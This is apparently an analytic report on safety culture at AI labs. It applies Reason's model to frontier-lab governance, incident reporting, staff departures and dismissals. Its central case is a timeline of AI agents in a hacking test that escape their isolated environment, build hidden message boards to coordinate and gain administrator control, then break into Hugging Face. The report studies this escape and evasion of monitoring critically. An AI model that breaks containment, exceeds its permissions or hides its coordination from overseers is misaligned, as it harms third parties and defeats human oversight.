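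This is a good argument against treating five satisfactory answers as proof of safety, but a weaker one against using the questions to find faults, because a bad answer can be informative even when a good one isn't. For example, if managers investigate complaints about themselves, staff have a reason to keep quiet whatever the rest of the culture is like. Kroll and colleagues also recommend practices that Reason would recognize, such as investigating failures in order to improve the system rather than to find a culprit.

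Their objection does suggest a useful addition to the learning question: whether the lab has agreed in advance what kind of finding will delay a release. For instance, a lab could commit that if a named safety test fails, it will postpone the launch until someone outside the product team is satisfied with the fix. Without such a commitment, staff have to argue each case from scratch as a deadline approaches.

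Kroll and colleagues also set aside the Swiss cheese model, saying that it assumes failures are random. This is not quite fair to Reason, who argues that a poor culture opens holes in every layer at once. Their stronger criticism is that the model does not easily account for accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. A lab could test an AI model and its output filter separately, find no fault in either, and still have an accident when it combines them. The reporting component is less vulnerable to this criticism than the Swiss cheese model, because staff who report odd but harmless events may reveal an interaction that nobody thought to test.

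### Whether internal culture is enough

A lab could also answer all five questions sincerely and be wrong. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a concept from research on *Challenger*. A practice that violates safety norms gradually comes to seem normal because nothing terrible has happened yet. On earlier shuttle flights, engineers had openly documented erosion of the rockets' rubber seals, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Eventually, people who urged caution had to prove that a launch was unsafe.

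Barkett and colleagues see the same conditions at AI labs, where each release without a catastrophe appears to show that the tests before it were good enough. This can happen even when an organization follows all its own procedures, so adding more internal procedures may not help. They conclude that a strong internal culture is necessary but needs independent oversight. They call for evaluators who do not depend on labs for access or money, and for published investigations like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of both the FAA and the aviation industry.

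The paper does not prove that labs are drifting in this way. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that safety researchers' resignations and repeated changes to safety frameworks would also fit organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. They suggest checking whether the changes follow new safety information, which would point to learning, or competitors' moves, which would point to drift. They also concede that AI developers are more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage, but doubt that awareness is enough.

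Reason's components are compatible with outside oversight, and oversight depends on some of them. Outside evaluators can test an AI model themselves, but they need candid staff to learn about ignored warnings or broken procedures. The expert panel on Boeing, for instance, learned about fear of retaliation largely by talking to employees. Barkett and colleagues themselves want labs to answer safety objections in writing and to escalate them outside the management chain that is under pressure to ship.

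California is also some way from requiring outside audits. According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, one state law creates a voluntary system of accredited auditors, and another will require AI auditors to register from 2029, but neither requires labs to be audited. In September 2026 the governor asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification and wider incident reporting. For now, outsiders will often have to rely on what labs choose to disclose.

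### What SAFE can offer without immunity

Barkett and colleagues also recommend an AI incident reporting system modelled on ASRS. A month earlier, on 4 August 2026, the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, had invited comments on a similar scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped draft it. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a neutral body that would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures and publish practical guidance.

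Any such scheme has to decide what counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition as of July 2025, and proposed including near misses. SAFE's draft is more specific. As described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report certain near misses, as well as any case in which an AI system:

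- accesses or exploits another organization's system without authorization;
- breaches confidential information;
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that this is unauthorized.

Even if the AI system had treated the target as a simulation, members would warn affected organizations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. They would publish preliminary findings within 30 days, where appropriate, and report on repairs within 90 days. They would also preserve the agent's prompts, actions and permissions, a record that an Nvidia executive compared to an aircraft's flight recorder.

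SAFE borrows the idea of confidential reporting from ASRS, but it cannot offer the same immunity. The FAA can waive a pilot's penalty because it has the power to impose one. SAFE would have no such power, and its draft leaves regulators and affected parties free to use their legal rights. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* points out that the records a member preserves could become evidence in a lawsuit against that member.

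Suppose a company thinks an unreported incident has a 20 per cent chance of becoming public, in which case it would have to pay $10 million in damages. The expected cost of silence is $2 million. If a report would lead to the same damages, reporting would cost $10 million. A waiver of the full amount would reduce that cost to zero, and the company would save $2 million on average by reporting.

The waiver gives less reason to report when the chance of discovery is small. A reader commenting on *Safe for Whom?*, a CircleID article by the pilot and former UN official Gabriel Accascina, argued that air traffic controllers can see a stray aircraft without a report from the pilot, whereas an AI oversight body would depend on what companies volunteer. When the reader asked what SAFE could offer, Accascina replied that at a basic level it would provide a common system of record where none exists.

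That would help the industry but give each company little reason to report. Accascina also wants SAFE to keep reports confidential and make the lessons public by default. Public lessons would do more good, but companies could then read them without contributing any. SAFE's backers are relying on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing threat intelligence. That habit may not carry over, because threat intelligence is largely about attackers, while a SAFE report would often describe the member's own failure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier labs, warned in May 2026 that confusing information sharing with incident reporting could damage a collaborative safety culture. SAFE's draft combines a confidential exchange with fixed deadlines and public findings.

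Legislators could supply some of the missing incentive. California's voluntary audit law lets a court treat an audit as relevant to a company's liability, but not as conclusive. A similar rule could give companies some credit for reporting promptly to SAFE. California could also reduce SB 53 penalties for companies that report candidly, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the reduction would be small.

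A lab can protect its own staff without waiting for any of this. British Airways promised not to discipline crew over reported incidents except in rare cases, and a lab could make the same promise to an engineer who admits to configuring a test badly. That would encourage internal reports, but other labs would learn about the problem only if the lab shared it. In August 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the Open Secure AI Alliance, the coalition behind SAFE. In early September, the Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

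## What policies, staff accounts and incidents show about the labs

Outsiders know the labs mainly through the documents the labs publish, which two groups have graded in detail. Staff accounts and incident reports are scarcer. Most concern OpenAI, and some contradict the published documents.

### Safety frameworks and outside grades

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each one against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from a risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, which borrows from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Campos also co-wrote the paper, so the scores partly show how far companies fall short of the raters' own ideal. Overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per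 cent.

The "risk culture" criteria are the closest to Reason's subject. They cover the example leaders set, staff awareness of risk and whether people speak up. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or lower. Nvidia scored highest, at 75 per cent, for building awareness of risk into daily work. Anthropic and xAI each scored 50 per cent.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assesses companies on more than their frameworks. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), it gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, partly from a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside reviewers graded each company in six domains, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the Hugging Face breach.

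Three of the four indicators for governance and accountability concern whistleblowing: whether a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The fourth concerns company structure. A single grade covers all four, so an employee cannot tell from a B how safe it is to report a problem.

The table compares three labs. The percentages come from the framework rating and the letter grades from the index.

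| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance overall | 49% | 35% | 12% |
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| People or bodies that challenge management | 25% | 50% | 10% or lower |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |

A lab can have a good policy and poor practice. The institute's reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but said that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They gave xAI an F for governance and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, although its framework had scored 50 per cent for risk culture a few months earlier. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored the presence of commitments, which may not reflect what companies do. Low scores can also mislead, because a company may run drills or review its mistakes without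 promising to do so in a framework.

### What departing staff say

On 3 October 2026 *The Atlantic* published an essay by David Robinson titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI. He helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

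OpenAI releases systems and strengthens its safeguards when problems emerge, an approach it calls "iterative deployment". Robinson, a safety staffer who quit the company, argued that this guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the models become more capable. He praised his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but said the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. He said labs should copy nuclear plants, with several layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's error does not end in catastrophe (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He thinks AI companies don't know how to work this way, but could learn from others.

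OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also said it was tightening security in its research systems and working more with outside testers. Both the reply and Robinson's complaint could be accurate, because the reply is about decisions on models and the complaint is about the pace of work.

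Robinson is a well-placed witness because he helped write the policy whose results he criticizes. But he is only one witness, and whether staff have enough time is separate from whether they feel safe reporting errors. Some online commenters, quoted in the Chinese outlet 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), wanted people who resign from AI companies over matters of conscience to disclose their shareholdings. Disclosure would help readers judge motives, but not whether the criticism is right.

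Other departures fit his account but don't prove it, since people leave jobs for many reasons. Сизов (2026) recalls in *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned before Robinson and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* lists a series of senior safety staff who have left OpenAI since May 2024, most recently its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. A company loses experience through turnover like this.

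Staff who resign publicly are those most willing to speak. A survey could in principle reach the others, and one run by a marketing agency reportedly found that 82 per cent of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern. Its sample and question wording are unknown, so the figure may not apply to frontier labs or to safety concerns.

### How OpenAI detected and disclosed the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The AI agents in the test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that accompanied it give this sequence:

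- **Late May:** A team inside OpenAI saw an agent reaching the internet without permission and using an improvised message board, on which agents left notes for one another in a shared software service.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and identified the message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
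- **5 July:** After agents had crashed the software service, responders discovered that agents had also gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and blocked the routes they knew about. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or see its significance.
- **7–8 July:** OpenAI resumed the tests. Within a day or so the agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board.
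- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- **19–21 July:** An alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected its agents to the breach on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and went public the next day.

Hugging Face discovered the attack through its own AI-assisted monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company did not yet know which model was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

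On this account, OpenAI was slow to understand what its agents were doing, but once it understood, it disclosed this quickly. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), criticises OpenAI for disclosing the incident only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. The order of events is correct, but it does not show that OpenAI concealed anything in those five days. The timeline is OpenAI's own, though outside groups helped check parts of the investigation. The security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings, and the research organizations METR and Redwood Research studied the models' behaviour.

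The failure was mainly in informed culture. Staff noticed the message board in May and responders identified it in June, yet the leaders handling the July outage did not know about it. A reporting form alone would not have solved this, because the people who had the information and the people who needed it were in different parts of the company. OpenAI's framework had scored well for arrangements meant to keep leaders informed of risks, with 90 per cent for its safety advisory committee and 75 per cent each for tracking risks and for reporting them to senior management. Those provisions mainly concern assessments of a model's capabilities and safeguards, whereas the warnings in May and June came from day-to-day research.

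OpenAI concluded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, published the same day, uses the milder "could have". Both attribute the missed warnings to a fault in how the company escalates concerns rather than to individuals, which is the approach Reason would want. How OpenAI treated the on-call staff who advised against stopping the test would be more direct evidence of whether it has a just culture.

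OpenAI is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It has also extended the automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Hugging Face made a similar change, so that serious warnings reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

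Under the new 30-minute rule, responders would need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts from the reasoning monitors, and the June alert came from a separate cybersecurity tool. The responders also knew that the June activity was real and still saw no need to stop the test. Staff could make a similar mistake under the new rule if they rate an alert as less serious than it is.

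OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But it had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the estimate is weak evidence of how they would perform in a different one.

### Three dismissals and the facts that would decide them

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". In a fuller statement reported by 爱范儿, OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed this and that their conduct had damaged the trust its work depends on.

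All three dispute the allegation and say they do not believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond what their jobs required. Their side comes largely from Koch's article, which argues against letting AI companies police themselves and whose authors say they help AI whistleblowers speak out. According to the article, Korbak had been a contact for one of the independent evaluators studying the Hugging Face breach. Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had made available to her, and reported it within minutes. Balesni said he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations.

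Reason's decision tree was meant for unsafe acts, and sharing information is a different kind of case. Its questions about intention, workable rules and what peers would have done still help to identify the facts that matter:

- **What the information was.** Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, accepts that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but says the type of information is crucial. Passing on details of a commercial product would be different from answering an evaluator's questions about the breach.
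- **What each researcher had permission to share.** Korbak's job involved talking to outsiders, so his instructions would show whether he went beyond it.
- **What happened with the email.** System logs could confirm when Wang opened it and when she reported it.
- **How OpenAI treated similar cases.** If colleagues had routinely shared the same material without punishment, the three would have had little reason to think it was forbidden.

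OpenAI has not said publicly which act led to which dismissal, so it is not safe to conclude that the dismissals were either just or unjust. A just culture does not excuse every act, so dismissal could be consistent with it if the researchers knowingly gave secrets to people with no right to them. But if OpenAI dismissed Wang for an accident that she reported herself, it punished behaviour that a reporting culture depends on, and O'Leary and Chappell's warning about disciplining even one person who reports an error would apply.

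Even if the dismissals were fair and the company had good legal or privacy reasons to say little about former employees, a general reference to "procedures" does not give other researchers who work with outside evaluators the guidance they need on what they can share. No company's framework fills this gap, as all 12 scored zero for committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

### Who can stop a run or a release

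The labs' written policies are clearer about how they approve a model than about who can stop one. Ten of the 12 frameworks scored 50 per cent or more for their procedures for deciding whether to go ahead with development or release. But most companies used phrases such as "may consider" about pausing development, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell who made the final decision or who had a veto.

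OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about a model and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without it. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing the leaders' power to override the group. The institute also found it unclear whether any body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer whose duties include approving certain training and release decisions. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether that officer is meant to make those decisions or to challenge them.

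Reason's flexible culture is mostly about the people on the spot, and the best evidence about them comes from the alert of 27 June. The on-call staff were close to the problem and correctly identified its source, but judged that the test could continue. Handing control to experts would not have helped, because the experts on duty underestimated the danger. OpenAI's responders lacked the shared assumptions that Weick recommends, in this case an agreed view of what an escaping agent meant and when to stop it. The new escalation rules are meant to provide that agreed view.

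OpenAI now lets paged responders end an experiment themselves. It is hard to tell from a written procedure whether they would do so under deadline pressure. Drills would provide better evidence. Nvidia commits in its framework to regular drills, which helped it score 75 per cent for escalation.

### Whether failures recur

The clearest repeated failure happened during the breach. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI closed the routes that agents had used, removed their credentials and rebuilt the software service. Two days later the agents had found another way out. Reason warned about this kind of local repair. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests before it understood that the agents were co-operating to find new ones.

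It is harder to establish whether similar failures continued after July. Koch lists attacks by OpenAI agents on a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites, which were revealed after the July breach. They would be evidence that OpenAI's repairs were inadequate only if they happened after the company made those repairs. Earlier attacks would instead suggest that the original problem extended beyond Hugging Face.

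Slow disclosure is easier to show. Koch says OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to criticism of the delays by admitting, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

OpenAI has also restricted or delayed its own models. It isolated the model behind most of the breach and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. Constantin reported that OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra around the end of September after the model failed the company's own safety tests. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model did not meet the company's standards, according to KLVI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026).

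A safety finding that changes a release date is strong evidence of learning. OpenAI's decision to hold the model back conflicts with a simple reading of Robinson's essay, published the same week, in which the company is always rushing towards its next launch. But the last-minute cancellation could also be a sign of the trial and error he described, if earlier planning should have caught the problem. It would help to know whether OpenAI set the pass mark before the test and who made the final decision. Koch gives a counterexample, in which OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though its own documentation described the model as harder to monitor.

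Changes to the frameworks are also hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger line, and that some had made pausing depend on what competitors did. Under Barkett and colleagues' test, changes made in response to rivals rather than new safety information suggest drift. Stelling and colleagues noted that outsiders often cannot apply this test because companies revise their frameworks without publishing what they changed and why.

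### Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic received the highest overall marks in both ratings and, like OpenAI, it has held back a model. It judged Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws, too dangerous to release without tight restrictions. But Anthropic has also retreated on pausing, and Coxon, who resigned, criticized it as well as OpenAI. Reuters noted that both companies had faced scrutiny over incidents in which safety controls failed or experimental systems behaved unexpectedly. A company can have these problems and still get good grades for governance, because the grades mostly reflect how it has organized its decision-making.

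The evidence on Google DeepMind comes mostly from documents. The company updated its framework to cover models that manipulate people or pursue the wrong goals, as well as the risks of using models inside the company, and its chief executive has said he would support a pause. Its governance marks are the lowest of the three labs. Without staff accounts or a detailed incident report, it is hard to know whether those marks reflect weak practice or sparse documentation.

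Uneven disclosure makes any ranking of the labs unreliable. OpenAI's failures are visible partly because it published a 37-page technical report on them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) then used that report to identify gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. A lab that had a similar incident and described it in two paragraphs would look safer. Counts of safety reports in aviation have the same weakness. For a fairer comparison, every lab would need to publish the same facts about each incident, including when staff first noticed a problem, when someone with the power to stop it found out, and what that person did.
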